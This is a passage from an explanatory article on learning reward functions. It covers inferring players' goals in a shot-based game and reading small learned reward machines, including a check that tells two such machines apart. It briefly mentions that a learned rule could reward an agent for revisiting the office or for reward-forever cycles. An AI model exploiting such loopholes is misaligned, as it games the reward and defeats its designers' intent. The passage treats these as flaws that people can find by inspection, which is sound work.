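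Real players are much less consistent. On goals held out from tuning, the method gave a player's typical shot only about 2.4 times the probability it would have under random guessing among the 36,000 possible shots. Even so, the method chose the right goal more often than chance for every number of options and on every level.

This is evidence that goal programs carry useful information about behaviour, but the test was easier than inferring a goal from scratch because the right answer was always among the options. The researchers also left out goals with fewer than six recorded shots or fewer than two that scored, which left 354. The method assumes that players aim for high scores, although some may have wanted to show a range of results.

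It also depends on the game having one action per attempt, which makes it feasible to simulate every possible shot. The toy-filled bedroom allows too many sequences of actions to simulate them all.

### What a person can inspect

A reward network trained on the same traces would also score any new trace, but its rules are spread over thousands or millions of numbers, so a person mostly has to test it one trace at a time. A small learned machine has a short list of states and edges that a person can read. Anyone who reads the rule "office after any earlier event" can see that it would reward an agent for visiting the office twice, even if no agent has done so yet. They can also look for missing failure edges or cycles that give reward forever.

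Software can check whether two machines ever give different rewards by running both on the same events and tracking the pair of states they are in. For the two coffee machines, the first "office" moves the pair from (u0, u0) to (u0, u1), and the second "office" gives rewards of 0 and 1, so the search finds a separating trace in two steps. Two machines with ten states each have at most 100 pairs to check, so the search either finds a difference or proves that there is none.

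The states of a learned machine have no names, though, so a person has to work out what each one means from its edges. Some of those edges may be wrong in ways that no possible trace reveals, as in the driving task. These errors matter if someone reuses the machine in a building where the agent can go back to the office without passing the coffee machine. Inspecting the machine also doesn't show how its events are detected, so if a neural network decides what counts as "coffee", that part of the reward is as hard to read as before.
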